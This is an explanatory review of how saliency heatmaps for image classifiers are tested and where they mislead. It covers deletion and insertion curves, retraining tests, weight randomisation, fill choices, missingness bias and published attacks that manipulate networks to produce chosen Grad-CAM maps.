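On CLIP RN101, the image network of a vision-language model, CoPAIR followed by PhaseWin matched the greedy search with about 40 percent of the runs. On ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier, the starting point made little difference to greedy search, so the benefit depends on the network. All these searches took far fewer runs than the 8,000 that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet-50, but RISE can use the same runs to make heatmaps for every class, while each search covers only one.

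For multimodal language models, Gu and colleagues used TRACE's set of regions directly, without ranking the rest. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, such as whether an object was in the picture, and kept only the selected regions visible. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then answered correctly in 255 of 270 cases, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B in 288 of 300. LLaVA-CAM, a CAM-style method, succeeded in about 70 percent of cases with the first model and 68 percent with the second, even though it could try every cutoff of its ranking.

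Part of this lead comes from the overlap between TRACE's search and the test, because TRACE looks for masks that raise the model's output for a given answer and the test then checks that answer. A mask that produces the right answer shows that the visible regions are sufficient for it, but not what led the model to the wrong answer when given the whole picture.

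## How is a heatmap tested, and what do the tests find?

Nobody knows exactly which pixels ResNet-50 relied on for a prediction, so researchers have no correct heatmap to compare against and must test heatmaps indirectly. They compare the map with an object that a person has marked, hide or reveal pixels in order of their heatmap values, retrain the network without the highlighted pixels, or replace the network's weights with random numbers. A method can do well in one test and badly in another because the tests measure different properties.

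### Comparing the map with annotations

The pointing game counts how often a map's brightest point lies on the marked object. The share of hits depends partly on luck, because if an object fills 60 percent of the picture, a random point lands on it 60 percent of the time.

Overlap tests use more of the map. The tester keeps the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area they share with the marked region by the total area the two cover. If the tester keeps 100 pixels, the marked region contains 50, and 30 are in both, the overlap is 30/120, or 0.25.

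Both tests measure localisation, so a faithful map scores badly if the network relies on the background. When Petsiuk and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on VOC photographs, CAM scored 90.6 percent in the pointing game and RISE scored 88.9 percent. They proposed the deletion and insertion tests to measure what caused the prediction.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test starts with the complete photograph. The program blacks out a fixed number of pixels at a time, starting with those that have the highest heatmap values, and reruns the network after each step until the whole photograph is black. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the class probability falls early and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise early and gives a large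 area.

Suppose two heatmaps of the same photograph produce these deletion curves:

| Pixels removed | Probability with map A | Probability with map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The area consists of four strips. Each is 0.25 wide and as high as the mean of its two probabilities:

$$\text{A: }0.25\,(0.65+0.375+0.325+0.15)=0.375$$
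$$\text{B: }0.25\,(0.75+0.35+0.075+0.025)=0.30$$

Map B has the better score, even though the top quarter of map A's pixels had the larger effect. If the tester counts only the first strip, A has the better score, with 0.16 against B's 0.19. Coarser steps also change the scores. With a single measurement at 50 percent, the areas are 0.40 for A and 0.275 for B, so the gap grows from 0.075 to 0.125 although the maps and the network are the same.

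Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion | VGG-16: deletion | VGG-16: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

(A lower deletion score and a higher insertion score are better.)

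RISE leads in every column. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's map is the same as CAM's except for the ReLU, so this order reverses the one in the pointing game, though the two tests use different photographs. The comparison doesn't include a random order of pixels, so it is hard to say whether a gap of 0.015 in the deletion score is large.

### What to put in place of a hidden pixel

Networks rarely see photographs with blacked-out patches during training, so when the probability falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar shape. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier can mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore use blur for insertion, which creates fewer sharp edges. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

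The choice can decide whether a method appears to work at all. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and tested seven heatmap methods on 116 scans. They hid patches in four ways. Three of them replace the patch with a value: far darker than anything in the scans, far brighter, or equal to the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer leave the patch out of its computation, so there is no need for a replacement value. These are the deletion scores for three of the methods and for a random order:

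| Order of removal | Very dark | Very bright | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout is Attention Rollout with added gradient weights.)

With the very dark fill, no method is clearly better than chance. Grad-CAM's score hardly depends on the fill, but the random baseline's score rises from 0.355 to 0.512, probably because very dark patches disrupt the network's predictions wherever they are, so the order of removal stops mattering. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four ways of removing patches. It also separates the heatmap methods best, but it works only on transformers.

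They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the fill. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, because they never differ by more than 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The evidence for the change in distance from chance is much stronger.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports a larger reversal. The researchers trained four networks to recognise defect patterns in 64-by-64-pixel maps of semiconductor wafers. They used Attention Rollout to make heatmaps for ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for the other three networks. Swin-Tiny, one of those three, is also a transformer, but it keeps its results in a spatial grid, as a convolutional network does. The table shows deletion scores for 198 wafers, first with each network's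 usual method and then with RISE.

| Network and usual method | Usual method, black fill | Usual method, blur fill | RISE, black fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With the black fill, ViT-Tiny has by far the best score of the usual methods. With blur it falls to third, and ResNet-18 leads. Jia and colleagues prefer black here because it matches the empty background and so removes a defect cleanly, while blur can leave part of a small defect visible. That is a good argument for wafers but not for photographs, where black is not a neutral value.

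Even with the black fill, the comparison between methods is also a comparison between grid sizes. ViT-Tiny's map has 16 by 16 cells, while Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 by 2, so part of ViT-Tiny's lead may come from its finer grid. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors vary together in their networks.

### Retraining the network or filling the gaps

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) addresses the problem by training a new network on pictures that already have pixels removed. Before training, the tester computes a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked pixels (say, 30 percent) with a constant colour. If the new network's accuracy is much lower, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the picture could not replace. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several heatmap methods scored close to a random ranking in this test.

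ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, but the heatmap explains the original one. Suppose the original network recognises tiger cats only by their stripes, and a faithful map leads to the removal of every stripe. The new network can learn to use the ears instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count a correct map as a failure. If the removed pixels always form the outline of a cat, the new network can also learn to recognise cats by the shape of the hole. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because each method needs a new training run for every share of removed pixels.

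ROAD (Remove and Debias) uses the original network without retraining it. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which keeps the image closer to those the network was trained on and makes the edge of the removed region harder to see. As with blur, the filled region can still contain traces of the removed evidence.

### Which class, and how confident the model is

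The tester has to choose which class's probability the curves follow. The breast MRI model was wrong for 43 percent of the test scans, so for those scans the predicted class differs from the true one. If the model mistakes a malignant lesion for a benign one, hiding the lesion may lower the probability of "benign" without lowering that of "malignant". Following the predicted class tests faithfulness better, because it tests the decision the model made.

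Attention Rollout produces the same map for every class, which puts it at a disadvantage against Grad-CAM, whose maps depend on the class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient methods' maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random deletion order, while HiResCAM's barely changed. This suggests that most of the useful information in Grad-CAM's maps lay in the differences between classes. But the averaged version also used absolute gradients instead of the ReLU, so averaging alone may not explain the worse score.

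The model's confidence affects the scores even if the quality of the map stays the same. If every probability in the example for map A were half as high, the area would fall from 0.375 to 0.19, and the map would seem better. A test that measures the drop in probability has the opposite bias, since a probability of 0.05 can fall by at most 0.05.

*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks to detect the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from images of single heartbeats. One network saw ordinary black traces, and the other saw traces with a coloured area that encodes the risk. They then applied eight heatmap methods to 125 at-risk heartbeats from 17 people with epilepsy. To measure faithfulness, they altered the highlighted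 regions and recorded how far the predicted risk fell.

Colour seemed to make the heatmaps much more faithful. For occlusion, median faithfulness rose from −0.63 to 0.82. But within the colour network, faithfulness correlated with the predicted probability of risk at 0.91 to 0.96, depending on the method. The colour network had flagged 85 of the 125 heartbeats and the other network only 23, so it had far more high probabilities that could fall. On the 20 heartbeats that both networks classified correctly, colour's advantage disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. Hutchinson and colleagues rightly conclude that most of the apparent gain came from better detection. Twenty heartbeats are too few to rule out a remaining difference, but the result is a strong reason to compare heatmaps only on predictions of similar confidence.

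Grad-CAM had a median faithfulness of 0.003 in the colour network, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the other methods. The researchers attribute the low score to stretching a coarse grid over a thin line. Grad-CAM's stability, which measures how similar the maps remain after small changes to the image, was 0.999. A map that never changed would also be perfectly stable, so high stability does not show that a map is faithful.

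### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that explains a network should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of this. In the first, weight randomisation, the tester draws a heatmap, then replaces the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from last to first, redrawing the map after each layer until the whole network is random. The second test compares heatmaps from a normally trained network with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

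The tester can compare the maps by eye or with a numerical measure. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three measures that Adebayo and colleagues used: the rank correlation of the pixels, the structural similarity of the images, and the correlation of their edge patterns. Visual and numerical comparisons can give different results. For some methods, the maps still looked alike after the ranking of their pixels had changed.

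Grad-CAM and plain pixel gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports that guided backpropagation's maps stayed similar even after the whole network had been randomised. These maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a trained network nor labels. Guided Grad-CAM still shows these edges when its Grad-CAM factor is no longer meaningful.

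The three-channel network from the CAM example shows why Grad-CAM passes so easily. Its weights were 1, 0.5 and −1. If randomisation swaps the first and the last, the map changes like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The brightest cell becomes the darkest, and the rank correlation is −1. In a pooled network, the final layer's weights are Grad-CAM's channel weights, so the map necessarily depends on them. Passing the test shows that the map depends on the network, but not that it does so in the right way, since random noise generated from the weights would also pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore treats passing as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

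Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the pictures in the original tests confound the results. In a photograph with one clear object, a trained network tends to use the object's edges, and random filters respond to the same edges, so a method that works can still fail the test by producing similar maps for the trained and randomized networks. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Yona and Greenfeld built pictures from several or partial objects to control where the relevant features lay, and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

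Their objection weakens the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. The method is still a poor explanation of a class, since Selvaraju and colleagues had already found that its images hardly differ between classes. Other tests don't always reveal this problem. In the heartbeat study, guided backpropagation had the second-best localisation of the eight methods in the colour network and a stability of 0.985. Hutchinson and colleagues call it one of the two best methods overall.

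### Comparing a heatmap with a random order

A deletion or insertion score means little without a reference score. The simplest reference is the score from removing or restoring pixels in random order. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used it for a small network that recognises hand signs, and *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used it for a similar network for plant diseases. Both tests used 200 pictures and took the replacement pixels from a blurred image.

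| Pictures | Deletion: heatmap | Deletion: random | Insertion: heatmap | Insertion: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.211 | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.211 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Plant diseases, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 and 0.356 | 0.225 | 0.925 and 0.932 | 0.902 |

(For plant diseases, the two values in each cell are in ascending order, not in the order of the methods.)

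On hand signs, Grad-CAM clearly beats chance in both tests. On plants, its insertion score of about 0.93 is higher than for hand signs, but a random order scores 0.902. In the deletion test on plants, both methods do worse than random. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture and shows symptoms in many places, so the network can still recognise the disease after the heatmap's brightest region is removed. They regard insertion as the more informative test for such pictures.

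Their explanation is plausible, but they chose between the tests after seeing the results. The random order also scatters small changes over the whole leaf, while the heatmap order removes one compact region. A fairer control would remove regions of the same size and shape in the wrong places, such as those marked by the heatmap of another picture. Without that control, the plant result neither confirms nor refutes the maps. The two studies also share two authors and nearly the same protocol, so they are not fully independent tests.

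Both studies also masked the pictures with the heatmaps and measured the average drop in the classifier's confidence. Confidence fell less with Grad-CAM than with Grad-CAM++, by 53.7 against 97.4 percent on hand signs and 41.5 against 61.6 percent on plants. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite when they introduced Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM drew the broader maps in both new studies, which fits the suspicion that larger maps score better on this measure.

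Both groups ran a weight-randomisation test. When they randomised the final layer and the last stage of their networks, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform. This shows that Grad-CAM is not merely an edge detector, though one would expect this result from its formula.

### Judging masking methods by masking

RISE blacks out regions of an image to find the important ones, and the deletion test then blacks out the regions that RISE marked as important. RISE may therefore score well partly because the test changes the image in the same way. If black patches in one part of the image distort the network's output, RISE will mark that part as important, and the deletion test will give it a good score for doing so.

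The wafer study raises this suspicion. With black fill, RISE's deletion scores were between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks, far better than those of any of the usual methods. Jia and colleagues infer from this small spread that the large differences between the networks' usual heatmaps came from the heatmap methods, not from what the networks had learned. That inference is reasonable for the black fill, but they repeated the test with blur only for the usual methods, so we don't know whether RISE would keep its lead when the test doesn't use the same fill as RISE.

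One reply to the charge of circularity is that RISE also beat Grad-CAM on the insertion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, which uses blur instead of black. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.727 and Grad-CAM 0.677. This is the best direct evidence that RISE's advantage does not depend entirely on the fill.

RISE can score below another method even when the test replaces pixels with black. Jia and colleagues repeated their study on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs with every defect annotated. The networks had to tell defective products from good ones.

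| Network | Deletion: usual method | Deletion: RISE | Overlap with defect: usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks that used Grad-CAM. Finer masks did not solve RISE's problem, possibly because scattered black patches on a product look like damage. The network would then report a defect under almost every mask, and RISE's averages would hardly differ from region to region. The table also shows that a map can do well on localisation and badly on deletion, as ViT-Tiny's usual map had the best overlap with the defects but the worst deletion score.

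The remaining reply is that if faithfulness means a region's effect on the output, a method that measures this effect directly should do well, so its success is not suspicious. This is true for the intervention tested, but the same regions may not matter under a different fill. The wafer results show how much the choice of fill can affect the results. A planted shortcut, such as the coloured dot in the test of D-RISE, gives a reference that does not depend on the fill.

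### What a good score supports

In the hand-sign network, blurring the pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest lowers the probability of the predicted sign faster than blurring random pixels, on average over 200 test pictures. Other networks should be tested separately, since the industrial study found differences between networks. Ways of replacing the pixels other than blurring should also be tested separately.

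An average score is also a poor guide to any single map. On the wafers, Grad-CAM's deletion scores for ResNet-18 had a mean of 0.495 and a standard deviation of 0.270, so some maps did far better than others. Deletion also hides everything in a region at once, so even a steep fall in the probability does not show which feature or channel caused it.

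## When do the heatmaps mislead?

A heatmap that highlights the wrong thing can still be correct. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* mentions classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by metal tokens. A faithful map of the horse classifier should highlight the watermark, and the fault then lies in the network. There are four possible combinations:

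| The network relies on | Map highlights the horse | Map highlights the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The horse | Correct map, sound network | Wrong map, so a sound network looks flawed |
| The watermark | Wrong map, so a flawed network looks sound | Correct map, flawed network |

A heatmap does the most harm when the network relies on the watermark but the map highlights the horse, because the user has no reason to look further. The map alone doesn't show what the network relies on, so the user has to change the photograph, for example by painting over the watermark, and see whether the prediction changes.

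Some maps are wrong because of how the CAM family uses channels and gradients, and others because of how masking methods alter the photograph. Rescaling each map can also mislead in both families.

### Heat on regions the network cannot use

Most CAM methods give each channel a single weight, even if later layers use only part of its grid. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests how this affects heatmaps for a network that cannot use the bottom of a photograph.

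They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left channels of 14 by 14 positions. The first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position, and they fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero so that those rows cannot affect the class score. The five remaining rows have wide receptive fields, so the network can still use the top 170 rows of pixels, but the bottom 54 rows, or 24 percent of the photograph, have no effect. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5 percent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the restriction.

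The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same class at the bottom. The first set joins pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and the second consists of generated pictures of one animal stacked on another. For each heatmap L, they measured the share of heat in the unusable part:

$$\mu=100\cdot\frac{\lVert L_{\text{bottom}}\rVert}{\lVert L\rVert}$$

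The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared values. A uniformly bright map would therefore score 49, not 24.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

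A score of 22.7 means that about 5 percent of the squared heat is in the unusable part at the bottom, so most of Grad-CAM's heat was above it. But the scores had a standard deviation of 13.4, so some maps were much worse. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, which makes sense because it ignores both the class and the layers that contain the restriction. Opti-CAM searches for a map that increases the class score, but heat at the bottom doesn't affect that score, so the search does nothing to remove it.

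Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. If the linear layer's weights for the bottom half are zero and all other weights are random, the expected Grad-CAM value at a position (i, j) satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert$$

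V is the number of channels, m is the patch of the photograph below that position, and τ is the standard deviation of the random weights. The grid measures h by w before pooling and h′ by w′ after. With more than 20 channels, the right side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black. The right side doesn't depend on whether the network uses the position.

The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment on the trained network. In an untrained network, the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, and the expected heat is positive only because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. About half of such networks would show no heat at a given position.

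Many current networks avoid this error at their last layer. In ResNet-50, global average pooling gives all positions in a channel the same weight, so the network can't use only some of them. The error can still occur at earlier layers and in networks without this pooling. HiResCAM is the obvious remedy in those cases, but it doesn't always perform better than Grad-CAM. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, which used a vision transformer, HiResCAM's maps did worse in the deletion test.

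HiResCAM had a perfect score but made the opposite error, which the score doesn't measure. Its maps were blank from pixel row 89 down (61 percent of the photograph), although the network could use everything down to row 170.

### Coarse cells and wide receptive fields

The blank area was too large because a cell's colour covers fewer pixels than the cell depends on. In this VGG-16, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels on the heatmap, but its receptive field is 196 pixels wide. The five usable rows of cells cover 80 rows of pixels, while their receptive fields reach down to row 170. If a dog's head at row 150 raises an activation in the fifth row of cells, the heat appears around row 72, whatever the image shows there.

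Networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with learned examples have the same problem. Like the CAM family, they compute their maps on the grid of a late layer, so a highlighted region can depend on pixels outside it. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) describes this misalignment and proposes measures of it and a way to compensate for it. For an ordinary classifier, a simple check is to alter only the pixels under the bright patch and see whether the class score changes.

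Newer architectures can also have coarse grids. For the wafer maps of Jia and colleagues, the last layer of the transformer Swin-Tiny has only 2 by 2 cells. Bilinear stretching makes the value in the middle of the heatmap the average of the four cells, so it can never exceed the brightest of them. One of the nine categories in the data is a defect at the centre of the wafer. Grad-CAM at this layer cannot make the centre stand out, even if the network relies on nothing else.

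Larger pictures give Swin-Tiny's last grid more cells, and at 256 by 256 pixels it has 8 by 8. ViT-Tiny's finer grid avoids the problem of coarse cells, but attention can still mix in evidence from distant patches.

### Vanishing gradients and missing counterevidence

Gradients of the class probability P, unlike those of the class score S, nearly vanish when the network is very confident, because the chain rule introduces this factor:

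$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial S}=P(1-P)$$

At a probability of 80 percent the factor is 0.16, and at 99.99 percent it is 0.0001. The map therefore gets fainter as the probability approaches 100 percent, even if the evidence in the photograph is stronger.

Lucas and colleagues ran VGG-19 on 12,525 photographs and counted the heatmaps that stayed dark even after rescaling. Grad-CAM produced dark maps when the class probability was close to 100 percent. A user could wrongly conclude from such a map that the network relied on no particular region.

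Starting from the class score removes the factor, but not all newer methods do this. ADAPT-CAM (2026) starts from the class probability.

The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM causes a different omission. In the three-channel example, the bottom right cell lowered the class score, and the ReLU replaced its value of −2 with 0. Suppose the third channel's activation there were 10 instead of 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&-9\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

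The class score is 1.25 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, but the final maps are identical. A map without the ReLU, with separate colours for positive and negative values, would show the difference. Some programs run Grad-CAM+ under the name Grad-CAM, as Lucas and colleagues did in their comparison, and these can lose evidence against the class at an earlier step.

### Networks altered to produce a chosen map

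Somebody with access to a network can make Grad-CAM show almost anything. Suppose a developer adds a fourth channel to the three-channel network. It has the same activations for every photograph, 100 at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere, and the developer gives it a weight of 10 for every class. This adds 10 · 25 = 250 to every class score, which the developer cancels by subtracting a constant of 250. All scores are the same as before, but the map changes:

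$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1001&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

After rescaling, the bottom left cell is 1 and the former maximum is 0.005. HiResCAM would show the same pattern.

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered VGG-16 so that its Grad-CAM heatmap showed a smiley face whatever the input. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.592 percent before the change and 71.594 percent after, a difference they attribute to rounding.

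A map that always shows a smiley is easy to notice, so they also built two less obvious versions. In one, a small random network draws a different pattern for each photograph. To give this pattern a large gradient, they added a sawtooth function to the class scores. The function rises steeply but drops back to zero before exceeding 0.01, so it hardly affects the scores. The other version produces the original network's maps unless the photograph contains a certain sticker, which then draws the heat. Its accuracy matched the original network's exactly, with and without stickers.

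These changes require extra parts that anyone who inspects the network's code could find. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed only the weights. They trained existing networks further, both to classify correctly and to produce a particular kind of heatmap. One version moved the heat to the border of the picture, and another dimmed the regions that had been brightest. They measured success on 10,000 photographs, using thresholds they had set themselves.

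| Network | Accuracy before | Heat moved to border: accuracy | Heat moved to border: success | Brightest regions dimmed: accuracy | Brightest regions dimmed: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% | 72.1% | 96.0% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 98.3% |

Swapping the maps of two objects was harder. On pictures containing an elephant and a fire truck, the Grad-CAM version succeeded on ResNet50 for 76.0 percent of one class's maps and 87.5 percent of the other's, but it almost never succeeded on DenseNet121.

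The extra training might have changed what the networks rely on, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this for the DenseNet121 they had retrained to dim the brightest regions of its heatmaps. When they altered parts of each photograph in the order given by the original heatmap, the retrained network's output fell almost exactly as the original network's had. When they used the order given by the new heatmap, the output fell less than with a random order. So the retrained network still relied on much the same regions, and the new map was wrong.

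Grad-CAM at the last layer of a pooled network divides the class score exactly among the cells, apart from the ReLU. So if the heat in the ResNet50 result is on the border, the border cells must contribute to the score. Their receptive fields reach the middle of the photograph, so training may have moved the evidence to those cells. It may also have added contributions that are the same for every photograph, like the smiley. In either case, the map correctly shows how much each cell contributes to the score, but it is a poor guide to which pixels matter.

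Neither study shows that ordinary training produces such networks, and Viering and colleagues write that Grad-CAM is not "broken" for normally trained models. They add that it is hard to rule out that the same failure could happen by accident. The risk is greater when the developer has something to hide. For example, Heo and colleagues used another heatmap method to conceal that an income classifier relied on race and sex.

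Both studies are from 2019 and used convolutional networks. But the constant-channel trick needs only a weighted sum and a constant, so it should also work on a transformer that averages its patch tokens.

Comparing the map with one from RISE is a useful check. RISE uses only the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every picture also get the same map from the same masks. A developer could still get around this check by training a network to recognise masked pictures and treat them differently.

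### Networks that respond to the mask

Even a network not designed to mislead can treat a masked picture differently, because the mask adds unfamiliar patches and edges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reproduces a photograph of a flatworm with random patches missing. The mask resembles a crossword grid, and a convolutional network classified the masked picture as "crossword puzzle".

Researchers call this effect missingness bias. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out pixels shifts predictions towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for the network to use the rest of the picture. LIME's explanations became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. The experiment did not test RISE, but RISE also blacks out pixels, so it is probably affected too.

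The effect on a heatmap depends on whether the bias varies across the image. If every mask lowered the class probability by 0.2, every pixel's RISE value would fall by 0.2 and rescaling would remove the change. But suppose a photograph shows a dog between a white wall and a dark doorway, and the network uses neither as evidence. Blacking out the wall creates a conspicuous patch that lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.2, while blacking out the doorway changes nothing. Occlusion then gives the wall an importance of 0.2 and the doorway zero, which wrongly suggests that the network recognises dogs partly by white walls.

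Users can check for missingness bias by randomly masking many photographs and counting the predicted classes. If "crossword puzzle" becomes common, the network is responding to the masks. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) likewise measures the bias by the shift in the overall distribution of predictions. The paper also proposes a calibration method to correct the bias, which suggests that the problem is still current.

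*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that leaving out the tokens of the hidden patches in a vision transformer greatly reduces the bias. However, this requires access to the network's internals, and the main practical advantage of masking methods is that they don't need it.

Using a transformer is not enough to avoid the bias. In the flatworm example, a small vision transformer's prediction stayed the same or changed to another reasonable one, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* concludes that transformers are much less prone to the bias. But the very dark fill seems to have disrupted Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI classifier, also a vision transformer. Transformers seem to handle missing patches in ordinary photographs better than fills far outside the normal range.

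### The choice of fill

Even if the network doesn't react to the mask's edges, the result depends on what replaces the hidden region. Suppose a region has a brightness of 0.2 and the network simply multiplies it by a weight of 3. Replacing the brightness x with a fill b lowers the score by 3(x − b):

| Fill | Brightness of the fill | Change in score | Apparent role of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
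| Black | 0.0 | −0.6 | Evidence for the class |
| Blur, with somewhat brighter surroundings | 0.3 | +0.3 | Weak evidence against |
| Grey | 0.5 | +0.9 | Evidence against |
| White | 1.0 | +2.4 | Strong evidence against |

Every row uses the same network and photograph. No fill gives the region's one true importance, because each measures the region's effect against a different alternative.

Like blur, other fills can leave evidence behind. Black paint over a black sheep leaves much of the sheep's outline. A generative model can produce a more natural picture, but if a dog's body is still visible, the model may paint a new head where the old one was. The result then depends on what the generator has learned as well as on the classifier.

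Some members of the CAM family have the same weakness. RSI-Grad-CAM starts from a black image, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting image is partly arbitrary. They write that the network should ideally give every class the same output for the starting image, but many different images could meet that condition.

Jia and colleagues found that their rankings changed with the fill, and they treat faithfulness as a property of the network, the heatmap method and the fill together. This is a reason for RISE users to make the map with at least two fills. A region that is bright with every fill is a safer finding than one that is bright only with black.

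### Small objects and sampling noise

RISE's mask cells are usually 32 pixels wide, so the method can hardly separate a small object from its surroundings. Suppose the output is 1 if a ball only a few pixels wide is visible and 0 if not. A pixel 8 pixels to the side of the ball lies in the same cell as the ball in about three quarters of the randomly shifted masks. In the remaining quarter, the ball is visible half the time. The pixel's value is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.875, compared with 1 for the ball and 0.5 for the distant background. After rescaling, the pixel has 75 percent of the ball's brightness.

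The tiny ball thus produces a bright spot that fades out over 32 pixels on each side. The user will still find the ball on an empty lawn, but if it is next to a dog that matters much more to the output, its contribution disappears in the edge of the dog's larger spot.

Smaller cells sharpen the map, but Sakowicz found that they also make it noisier. The random error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

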